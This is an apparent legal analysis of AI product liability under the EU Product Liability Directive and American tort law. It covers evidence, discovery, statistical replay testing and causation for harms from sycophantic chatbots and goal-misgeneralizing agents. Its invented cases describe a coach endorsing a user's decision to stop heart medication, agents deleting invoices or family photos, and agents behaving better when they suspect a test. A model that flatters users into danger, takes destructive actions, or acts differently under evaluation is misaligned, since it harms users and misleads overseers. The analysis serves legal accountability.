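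A company also becomes a manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's product outside the original maker's control and then supplies the result. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. Teaching a general assistant the names of a shop's products would not qualify, but fine-tuning it into a romantic companion probably would, unless the developer had considered companion apps in its risk assessment.

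Where the fine-tuning happens may affect the result. When a developer runs it on its own servers with data that the customer uploads, the developer performs the modification, or at least authorises it. The product therefore stays within the developer's control, and the developer can't blame a defect on later changes. A developer is in a better position if the customer downloads the weights and tunes them independently. Under the recitals, a maker does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible. But a claimant could argue that a licence that expressly allows people to modify the weights amounts to authorisation.

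### A wellbeing app tuned on thumbs-up clicks

An invented case shows how these rules divide responsibility. A large developer licenses a general model to a small firm, which fine-tunes it to improve its Portuguese. An app company takes the small firm's version, tunes it on its own computers to get more thumbs-up clicks, and sells it as a wellbeing coach. A user tells the coach that he feels fine and has decided to stop taking his heart medicine. The coach congratulates him, and he ends up in hospital.

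Experts run 1,000 similar messages through each version. The developer's model and the small firm's version each endorse the dangerous decision 8% of the time, compared with 60% for the app company's version.

The app company is the manufacturer of the coach. It would struggle to argue that the public must accept this much agreement from a product sold to improve people's wellbeing. It would be liable even if the flattery had come entirely from the developer's model, because it built that model into its app. The small firm is a component maker, but its work didn't make the model more sycophantic.

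The developer is also a component maker, and it has two good arguments. It can argue that a model endorsing such decisions 8% of the time is not defective. It can also rely on Article 11, which exempts a component maker when the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Here the defect seems to come from the app company's decision to train on clicks.

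The user could reply that the app company only enlarged an existing flaw. In the idealised account described earlier, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement, and going from 8% to 60% multiplies them by about 17. The same tuning would have taken a model that began at 1% to only about 15%. On these figures the developer's starting point made a large difference, but a court would still have to decide whether 8% was too high for a general model. The user's case against the developer would be stronger if the developer had supplied the tuning tool and recommended thumbs-up clicks as the reward.

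If both companies are liable, the user can collect the full award from either of them. If a court awards €300,000 and the app company has only €50,000 left, the developer may have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover a share from a company that is nearly bankrupt. The German government's bill would divide the cost between them mainly according to who caused more of the harm. A small software firm can agree in advance with the company using its component that the company won't seek reimbursement from it, but this doesn't affect the injured person's rights.

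Goal misgeneralization would more often make the original developer liable. Suppose a developer's file-tidying agent has learned to delete the largest files, and an app company connects it, unchanged, to families' photo storage, where the largest files are wedding videos. The app company is liable to the families as the manufacturer of the app, but the wrong goal came with the model, so the developer can't easily blame the app's design. The developer might have a stronger defense if it had sold the agent only for servers with backups and said so in the instructions.

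American law has a similar rule for component makers. Under section 5 of the third Restatement, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it played a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination is defective. The second rule could apply to a developer whose engineers helped the app company plan its tuning. The Directive has no exact equivalent, though a court might decide that this developer was one of the app's manufacturers because it helped develop the app.

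### Models that developers give away

The exemption for free and open-source software can leave a gap in this chain. The recitals describe it as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can use, change and pass on. A university group that publishes a small model on an open repository, with no commercial purpose, would not be liable for it. If the app company built its wellbeing coach on that model, the user could sue the company but not the group.

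The directive's treatment of companies that publish their models' weights is less clear. Under the recitals, supplying software is a commercial activity if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A developer that gives its weights away but charges for access to the same model on its servers could argue that the download is free, while a claimant could argue that the free version exists to attract paying customers. Some open models might not qualify as open-source software anyway, because their developers keep the training code private or restrict how people may use them.

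### Older models and later updates

As first published, the Directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. In May 2026 the EU corrected the wording to "after 8 December".

Models that reached the European market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. An update can bring such a model under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one. If the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, the new product counts as supplied when the change happens. Smaller updates don't restart the ten-year limit on claims, so they probably don't move a product from the old law to the new one.

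| Invented history | Law that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Released in June 2026, no changes | 1985 directive |
| Released in June 2026, minor repairs in February 2027 | 1985 directive |
| Released in June 2026, much more flattering after an update in February 2027 | The Directive, if the change is substantial |
| New model released in February 2027 in an existing app | The Directive |

The third case would cause the most argument. The update changes how the model performs and makes it more dangerous, but the new law applies only if the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee the change. The developer might point to a sentence in that assessment saying updates could affect the model's tone. A court should be sceptical of this, because a vague sentence could otherwise keep a product under the old law indefinitely.

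In the fourth case, replacing the model would usually be a substantial change to the app as well, because the model produces the answers. This matters because the developer might say that the product is the app, which has been on the market for years.

Someone who first subscribes to an unchanged older model in 2027 could also argue that the new law applies because they received a new unit. For physical goods, the date applies to each unit rather than to the product line, so the new law covers a kettle that its maker first sells in 2027, even if the design is older. The comparison is doubtful for a hosted model because all users share it.

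The Directive may also cover some AI testing that American product law leaves out. It applies to products "put into service", meaning that a business uses them in the EU before anyone has sold them. It also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. If a developer tested hacking agents on servers in Ireland and one damaged a stranger's computer, the stranger could argue that the developer had put the agent into service. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products put into service, so a court might decide that a trial run does not count. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use this argument.

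### Germany and Austria

Member states must write the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and generally may not adopt stricter or weaker rules. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

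The government described its bill as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. The bill mostly rearranges the Directive to suit German legal habits. It begins with a single rule that makes the manufacturer liable, and its list of circumstances closely follows Article 7. It keeps the old law for products placed on the market up to and including 8 December, which avoids the one-day gap that the EU corrected in its own text about two months later. Wagner praises the drafting. He thinks complaints that the new rules burden companies came too late, since Germany must implement the Directive and cannot correct it.

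The German government estimates that the country's courts handle roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year and that about 2,000 are appealed. Under the Directive, member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. Lawyers in one country will therefore be able to see how courts elsewhere have interpreted the recital on unexpected behaviour.

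Austria is late in transposing the Directive. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the consultation on Austria's draft had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria acts, someone injured there by a new chatbot can't rely directly on the Directive against a private developer, because a directive binds states, not companies. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing statute, as far as its wording allows, in line with the Directive. The injured person might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. In the meantime, the same chatbot could be subject to different rules in Germany and Austria.

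### The AI Act and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The second half of the Article 7 test, the safety that law requires, connects product liability to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Wagner points out that the Directive contradicts itself here. A product that lacks legally required safety is defective under Article 7, but under Article 10 breaking a mandatory safety rule only creates a presumption that the product is defective, which the developer can try to disprove. Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict.

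Few of the AI Act's rules fit sycophancy or goal misgeneralization well. The Act bans some purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. That ban might apply to a developer that deliberately used flattery to keep vulnerable people talking, but probably not to one whose biased ratings produced flattery by accident. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, which is closer to the problem in goal misgeneralization. But those requirements mainly cover listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and many chatbots and coding agents are not covered.

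A package of amendments known as the AI omnibus has also weakened the AI Act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer can't breach the delayed duties until they apply, and it could even argue that the public isn't entitled to expect protection that lawmakers have chosen to postpone. But the two halves of Article 7 are alternatives, so an AI system can be defective without breaking any safety rule. Obeying the Act would excuse a developer only if obeying it had caused the defect.

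In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to cover harm that product liability doesn't reach, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to Wagner, the directive would have helped people suing under ordinary national law, with better access to evidence and with presumptions about causation. He thinks the Commission was right to drop it. But if he is also right that a chatbot's advice is only information, people harmed by sycophantic advice are among those who lose most from the withdrawal, because they would have to sue under national law, usually by proving fault, without that help.

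Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Stanciuc quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Her comparison supports the Directive more than it supports another law, because the Directive already makes manufacturers of both chargers and AI software liable without proof of fault. Her call for rules on testing and development is stronger, because the Directive may not cover them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

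Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act regulates developers and does not itself give injured people a right to compensation.

Another member, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, spoke with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. The Directive already resolves much of this difficulty for a person injured by a defective app, because any liable company can be required to pay the full amount. A business whose records an agent destroys doesn't have this protection and must rely on its contracts or national law.

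## The evidence a claimant needs and how to obtain it

In both Europe and the United States, the developer holds most of the evidence for a product defect or negligence claim. A user may have a copy of the conversation, but the developer has the model that produced it, the training records and staff messages about the model's faults.

| Evidence | Use in a sycophancy case | Use in a goal misgeneralization case | Who usually has it |
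|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation or action log | How the replies changed as the user's beliefs did | What the agent did, in what order, and on what instructions | Developer; sometimes the user or the business running the agent |
| Exact model version, system prompt and stored memory | Which product to test | Which product to test | Developer; a deployer has its own prompt |
| Reward design and ratings | Whether training favoured agreement | Whether the reward was correct on the training cases | Developer |
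| Safety tests | Whether anyone measured sycophancy before release | Whether any test separated the intended goal from others | Developer; sometimes outside testers |
| User trials | Whether users preferred the flattering version | Whether early customers saw unwanted actions | Developer |
| Internal warnings | What staff knew, and when | What staff knew, and when | Developer; sometimes former employees |
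| Comparison model | Whether a safer version would have replied differently | Whether a safer version would have acted differently | Developer, unless the other version is still on sale |

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the ChatGPT claimants will ask for safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

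The reward model may be the most revealing evidence in a sycophancy case. An expert could write answers to the claimant's own messages, some agreeing with the claimant and others correcting them, and score the answers with the developer's reward model, as Shapira and colleagues did with public reward models. If the agreeing answers score higher, the expert has found a flaw in something the developer built and chose to use in training. In a goal misgeneralization case, the claimant must instead use the same records to show that the reward was correct on the training cases.

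### Retired models and deleted logs

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users could no longer test it there. Removing a model from an app doesn't destroy its weights, but a claimant may then need a court order to have the model run.

The name "GPT-4o" also covers more than one model. In a May 2025 post about the flattering update, OpenAI said it had made five major updates since the launch a year earlier. Two people who used GPT-4o may therefore have used different weights, so a claimant needs the version that was live when they used it. They also need the system prompt, the filters, the stored memory and the setting that controls how randomly the software picks words, because the replies depended on those too.

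If the weights are gone, the claimant has only the original conversation, which is a single sample. One harmful reply cannot show whether the model answered that way three times in ten or once in ten thousand. If the reward model is gone, the claimant also loses the most direct evidence of why the model answered as it did. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment is useful, but rating data and old system prompts need separate protection.

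OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, so someone who deletes a conversation may destroy the best evidence in their own case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling copyright suits over ChatGPT's training, ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. That obligation ended in September 2025, so a chat that an injury claimant has deleted since then may no longer exist.

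An American company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may similarly conclude that evidence was unfavourable to a party that intentionally destroyed it. Routine deletion before anyone complained will rarely meet either standard.

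A claimant's lawyer should therefore write to the developer immediately and name the account, the dates and the model. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a single user, region or product line. A developer with such a system can't easily argue that saving one person's chats would be too burdensome.

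### Replaying a conversation 200 times

A claimant who has the log and both versions of the model can measure how the versions differ.

Suppose the sleepless woman in the earlier example tells a chatbot about her secret mission, and it congratulates her. An expert feeds the conversation, ending with her message, into the version she used and collects 200 replies. The expert then does the same with a proposed safer version. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote which reply mark each one as harmful or not, using criteria fixed in advance. They find 58 harmful replies from the first version and 14 from the second.

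The rates are 58/200 = 29% and 14/200 = 7%, a difference of 22 percentage points. Because the software picks words partly at random, another 200 replies from each version would give slightly different counts. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.29 × 0.71/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 to 29 points. If experts repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

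The excess share is the part of the first version's harmful replies that goes beyond the safer second version's rate. Here it is (29 − 7)/29, or about 76%. Even if the second version had failed only where the first also failed, it would have avoided 44 of the 58 harmful replies. The 95% interval for the excess share is about 58% to 86%.

This is strong evidence that the two versions behave differently in this conversation and that the difference isn't due to chance. It doesn't show that the developer could have built the second version in time, or that the second version is safer overall, since it might refuse help to other people who need it. The claimant needs separate proof that the reply led to an injury.

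The test also doesn't show that sycophancy was the reason. The first version might be worse at recognizing mania. To check, the expert could change the woman's message so that she doubts the mission, and see whether the model's answer changes to match her view.

A quick demonstration proves almost nothing, because the model samples its answers at random. A developer's lawyer who types the conversation into the version the claimant used would get a harmless answer 71% of the time, and five in a row about 18% of the time. The expert also needs to use the original randomness setting, because with randomness turned off, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, and the measured rate of harmful answers could come out close to 0% or 100%.

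### Memory and long conversations

Memory can change the result. Suppose the chatbot had stored months of notes about the woman's mission, and the developer no longer has them. The expert runs both versions with a blank memory, and the first now gives 24 harmful replies instead of 58, while the second still gives 14. The rates are 12% and 7%, and the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 points. The expert can no longer rule out that the versions are equally safe, although the product she used was much worse. Memory could also work in the developer's favour, for example if a stored diagnosis had made the model more careful.

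Long conversations cause a different problem, because each message from the user responds to the reply before it. Once the safer version gives a different answer, the rest of the log no longer fits. The expert can keep the recorded conversation and test one reply at a time, but the safer version then has to continue a conversation that the other version has already led astray. Anthropic found that its newer models often failed to correct course in that position, so this method may underrate the safer version. Alternatively, a second AI can play the user from the start. That lets the conversation develop naturally, but the developer can object that nobody knows what the real user would have said.

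A developer's expert could also point out that the 76% applies to a single reply. If the conversation contained ten such moments, each with the same independent rates, the first version would give at least one harmful reply in about 97% of conversations and the safer one in about 52%. The excess share would fall to 47%, below the "more likely than not" standard in an ordinary civil case. The claimant could answer that the first version would give 2.9 harmful replies on average and the safer one 0.7, so if the harm builds up with each reply, the reduction is still 76%. The right calculation depends on whether one harmful reply was enough to do the damage.

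### Tests that separate rival goals

Replaying an accident is less informative for goal misgeneralization than for sycophancy. An expert testing for sycophancy knows which tendency to look for, but nobody knows in advance what wrong goal an agent has learned. In the earlier example, an agent asked to free space on a server deleted the company's invoices, which were the largest files. Suppose they were also the oldest. Even if the agent deletes them in all 200 replays, the expert can't tell from those results whether it learned to delete the largest files or the oldest ones.

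The expert has to build servers on which the two explanations predict different actions. These invented results come from 50 runs on each of four servers:

| | Invoices are the oldest files | Invoices are recent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices are the largest files | Deleted in 46 runs | Deleted in 44 runs |
| Invoices are small | Deleted in 4 runs | Deleted in 5 runs |

Size makes a large difference and age makes almost none. Testing a third possibility, such as the folder's name, would double the number of servers to eight. The expert should then write down what the size explanation predicts for quite different material, such as a photo archive, before running the agent on it. An explanation that predicts new cases is much more convincing than one fitted to the accident afterwards. Brown and Young checked their maze results this way.

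Two other explanations remain, lack of skill and reward hacking. To test for lack of skill, the expert can stop the agent just before the deletion and ask which files the company needs. If the agent names the invoices and then deletes them when it resumes, it didn't mistake them for junk. The researchers who investigated Mythos 5 similarly compared the model's statements with its actions. Ruling out reward hacking still requires the developer's grading records.

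An agent may also behave better when it suspects a test, so tests on servers rebuilt from real logs are more reliable evidence than tests on obviously artificial ones. No set of tests can exclude every possible goal. For example, "delete the largest files" and "delete whatever frees the most space per command" may lead to the same deletions on every server tested. But a civil court doesn't need that much certainty, and either goal would support the same complaint.

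### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. In principle, a claimant could use it to show a jury the unwanted goal itself, but in 2026 it is more useful for supporting other evidence than for replacing it.

For sycophancy, the most useful technique measures a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found such directions for sycophancy and other traits in two small open models. Pushing a model's activity along the sycophancy direction made its answers more sycophantic. The researchers could also estimate, before training, which data would make a model more sycophantic. An expert with a commercial developer's weights and data might use this technique to link a particular batch of ratings to the flattery, which a replay can't do.

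*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models favour, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. This gives claimants a good argument for access to weights and training data. But the researchers had planted the goal and could check the teams' answers, whereas after a real accident there is no known answer to check against.

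An expert could also misread an internal measurement, because a pattern that accompanies sycophancy in the expert's test questions might reflect ordinary warmth in a claimant's conversation.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is cheaper to examine, and jurors can read it. A written plan to break a rule is good evidence, but the absence of one proves little, as Google's accidental training run showed.

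### American discovery

In the United States, claimants get most of this material through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and let the other side question witnesses under oath. Federal judges limit discovery to what is relevant and proportionate to the case. California's discovery rules are at least as broad.

In their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the coordinated ChatGPT claimants predict discovery of "terabytes" of data, along with testimony from company staff and experts. The order paused all discovery motions until a coordination judge took over, although the parties still had to try to resolve existing disputes between themselves. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over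 Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination helps claimants because one search for the reward design or the safety tests can serve all of them.

The conversation logs have caused the sharpest disputes. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that OpenAI is withholding his complete chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement (Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*). If OpenAI can argue in one case that excerpts mislead, claimants in another can use the same argument to seek complete logs.

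A court can order a company to hand over chat logs quickly when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former partner's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and to give her lawyers his chat logs by the end of that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Access to another person's logs matters for bystanders because they have no copy of the conversation.

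Developers may object that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, bars some online services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. If it covered ChatGPT, a bystander might not be able to get a user's chats from OpenAI with an ordinary civil subpoena. OpenAI raised the Act in suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege negligence. According to Michigan Public (2026), they also allege that a version of ChatGPT was dangerously defective.

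On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the shooter's logs made public on 8 December, except for passages about weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Another judge could still decide that the Act applies, because her ruling was about whether to keep court papers sealed and found only that OpenAI had not made its case. OpenAI has also asked a Canadian court to review a demand for documents from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

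The copyright suits show that courts may order a developer to disclose a large volume of other users' conversations. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million anonymised logs, but then wanted to hand over only the conversations that touched on the claimants' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. In December 2025 she refused to reconsider, saying OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were anonymised and a protective order restricted their use (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). A district judge upheld her order in January 2026 (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)).

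A similar sample could help fill the largest gap in the sycophancy evidence, which is how often chatbots endorse dangerous beliefs in ordinary use. A pattern found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times in 20 million logs. The earlier sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. A new one with the same exclusions would also be incomplete, and people may be most likely to delete the conversations relevant to these claims. Injury claimants would also need their own court order to obtain logs, since protective orders normally limit the use of documents to the case in which they were produced.

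Training data is also available in principle. In January 2025 a federal judge in another copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce a dataset it had used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). That case was about what the data contained, so the dataset was obviously relevant. Someone injured by sycophancy has a stronger claim to the human ratings used in training than to billions of web pages, and a judge would probably be more willing to grant that narrower request.

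### Expert testimony

Judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court said judges could consider whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control it, and how widely experts accept it.

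A careful replay does well on this list because the other side can repeat it and the margin of error follows from a formula. Its weak points are the choices the expert makes before calculating the results. If the expert defined "harmful" after reading the replies, or picked the worst of 300 conversations to replay, the result is precise but biased. If an AI judge marked the replies, as in much of the research on sycophancy, the expert should have people check a random sample and report how often they disagree with it.

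The size of the effect also matters. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the court said that a jury could infer from the families' statistics that a drug had probably caused a particular child's birth defects only if those statistics showed that the drug more than doubled the risk. A doubled risk means an excess share of exactly 50%. In the invented replay, the harmful rate is more than four times as high.

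California state courts use somewhat different rules. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions, and upheld the exclusion of an expert who had predicted enormous profits for a small maker of dental implants. *People v. Kelly* (1976) separately requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. That case involved identifying people from pictures of their voices, a technique whose certainty jurors overestimated.

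Counting replies is easy for jurors to understand and probably doesn't need special treatment under *Kelly*. A chart of a model's internal activity labelled "sycophancy" is much closer to a voiceprint. An expert who wants to use such a chart should at least show that it matches the replay results.

### Later fixes as evidence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, claimants generally can't prove negligence, a defect or a need for a warning by showing that the developer made the product safer after the harm occurred. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs for fear that juries would treat them as admissions of fault. Claimants may use the evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes it. The developer can usually keep the evidence out by conceding feasibility.

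California is more generous to claimants. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars evidence of later remedial measures when it is offered to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle accident blamed the aluminium gearbox, and the maker later switched to a stronger iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. In 1984, the court extended this rule to later warnings.

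The choice of court therefore matters. The family of Suzanne Adams is suing in state court over her death, while her son's estate is suing in federal court over his. Both suits include strict liability and negligence claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to claims under state law, so a measure that OpenAI took after the deaths could be used to prove a defect in the state trial but not in the federal one. The state judge would tell jurors to ignore the measure when deciding negligence.

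Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury, so they can apply to the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update at the end of April 2025 only if the claimant was injured before then.

| Date of injury | Federal court | California court, strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Little use as proof of a defect, since the person never used the update | The same |
| While the update was live | Barred as proof of a defect; allowed on feasibility if OpenAI disputes it | Allowed |
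| After the withdrawal | Rule 407 does not apply | Allowed |

In the last row the withdrawal shows what OpenAI already knew when the person was hurt.

OpenAI's published explanations of the episode may be easier to use than the withdrawal. In a 1989 case over an air crash in Bali, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a report on an accident's causes is not a safety measure, so Rule 407 does not exclude it. By that reasoning, even someone injured while the update was live could use OpenAI's account of how the thumbs-up signal weakened the main reward. OpenAI could answer that jurors couldn't hear the account without also learning of the withdrawal.

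### Disclosure under Article 9

Courts in many EU countries traditionally give claimants much less access to an opponent's files, but the European Union directive narrows this difference. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. A chat log, medical records and a few replays on a public version of the model should normally be enough, though a bare statement that the chatbot was sycophantic probably would not be.

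The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. A developer would call its reward design a trade secret, but under the Directive secrecy is a reason to control access rather than refuse it. A court could therefore let an independent expert test the reward model without giving the claimant a copy.

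Two details are particularly useful against AI developers. A court can require evidence in an easily understandable form, which should prevent a company from answering with millions of unsorted log entries. According to the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A court could therefore ask for a table showing which model version, prompt and filters were in use on each day of a conversation. Whether it could also order a developer to run 200 replays is less clear, because replays would produce new evidence rather than organise existing evidence.

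Article 9 also has gaps. Claimants can use it only against defendants, so a user who sues an app company cannot use it against the developer that supplied the model unless the user sues both. It doesn't require companies to preserve evidence before a claim, and a model deleted years earlier is no longer "at the defendant's disposal". Article 9 also allows a developer that shows a need for evidence to ask for the claimant's own, which might include messages to friends or conversations with other chatbots.

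A living user can get some of the records without suing, because EU data protection law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. That law doesn't cover the data of people who have died, so bereaved families depend on national rules or Article 9.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In five situations the court presumes one of these points, and the developer then has to disprove it.

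If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product is defective. This is harsher than what most American judges would impose, because it doesn't depend on bad intent. A developer with a doubtful reward design might still prefer to disclose it, since the presumption is hard to rebut when the court knows the developer has withheld evidence.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk in question. Under the recitals, this covers products that cannot log their own operation as the law requires. The AI Act requires such logs only of high-risk systems, so a missing logging function will seldom help claimants in sycophancy or goal misgeneralization cases.

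An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle, has the same effect. An agent that deletes a family's photographs after being told to keep them could reasonably count as an obvious malfunction. Sycophancy fits the category poorly, as it does under the American malfunction doctrine.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. Under the recitals, the court should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. Lost files are typical of an agent that deletes too much. Whether a psychotic episode is typical of sycophancy is a medical question with little case law so far, so the presumption will help later claimants more than early ones.

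The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most for AI. It applies when, despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity and give the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive but doesn't have to prove it or explain the AI system's characteristics.

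A developer can exploit a tension between these two conditions. It can argue that proof was not so difficult if the claimant presents a replay test with a narrow interval, or that a defect isn't likely if the claimant presents very little. The claimant's best reply is that the two conditions concern different amounts of proof. In countries where judges must normally be almost certain, a test on a slightly different version or without the original memory might show that a defect is likely but still leave real doubt, because the exact product no longer exists.

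On that reading, the presumption suits goal misgeneralization better than sycophancy. A claimant can show sycophancy by counting flattering replies, whereas identifying an agent's goal takes dozens of artificial environments, plus training records that few outsiders can interpret. But courts may not need to know the goal. If an agent often deletes protected files, a claimant can show that by counting too, and may then be unable to plead excessive difficulty in proving the defect.

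### Choosing a route

| Route | What it can produce | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own export or data request | The conversation and some account data | Nothing about training or other users |
| Outside tests of a public model | Rates of harmful replies | The version, prompt or memory may differ |
| Regulators and state attorneys general | Internal documents, sometimes before any private suit | Officials choose the questions and may keep the answers confidential |
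| US discovery | Documents, data and sworn testimony, including from companies outside the suit | Cost, delay and disputes over privacy |
| Article 9 | Relevant evidence, in a usable form, with a presumption if the defendant refuses | Defendants only; no general right to question staff under oath |

European claimants can sometimes combine the last two. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for a foreign case. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a court can grant such a request even if the foreign country's own rules would not allow it. It also said that this help is less necessary when the company is already a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can order disclosure itself. The procedure is therefore most useful where Article 9 is weakest,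 such as when a German user sues a local app company but a San Francisco developer that is not a defendant holds the reward records.

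## Causation and the kinds of harm that can be compensated

A claimant with complete logs and a convincing replay can still lose on causation. The claimant must show that the defect produced the AI system's reply or action, and that the reply or action caused the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation will probably decide the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI. Claims over agents are more likely to fail because the law doesn't compensate the kind of loss involved.

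### But-for causes and substantial factors

The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the defect. If a lorry knocks over a stepladder, the ladder's narrow base is not a but-for cause of the fall, because a ladder with a wider base would have fallen too. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two such fires merge and destroy a house, each person who started one can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

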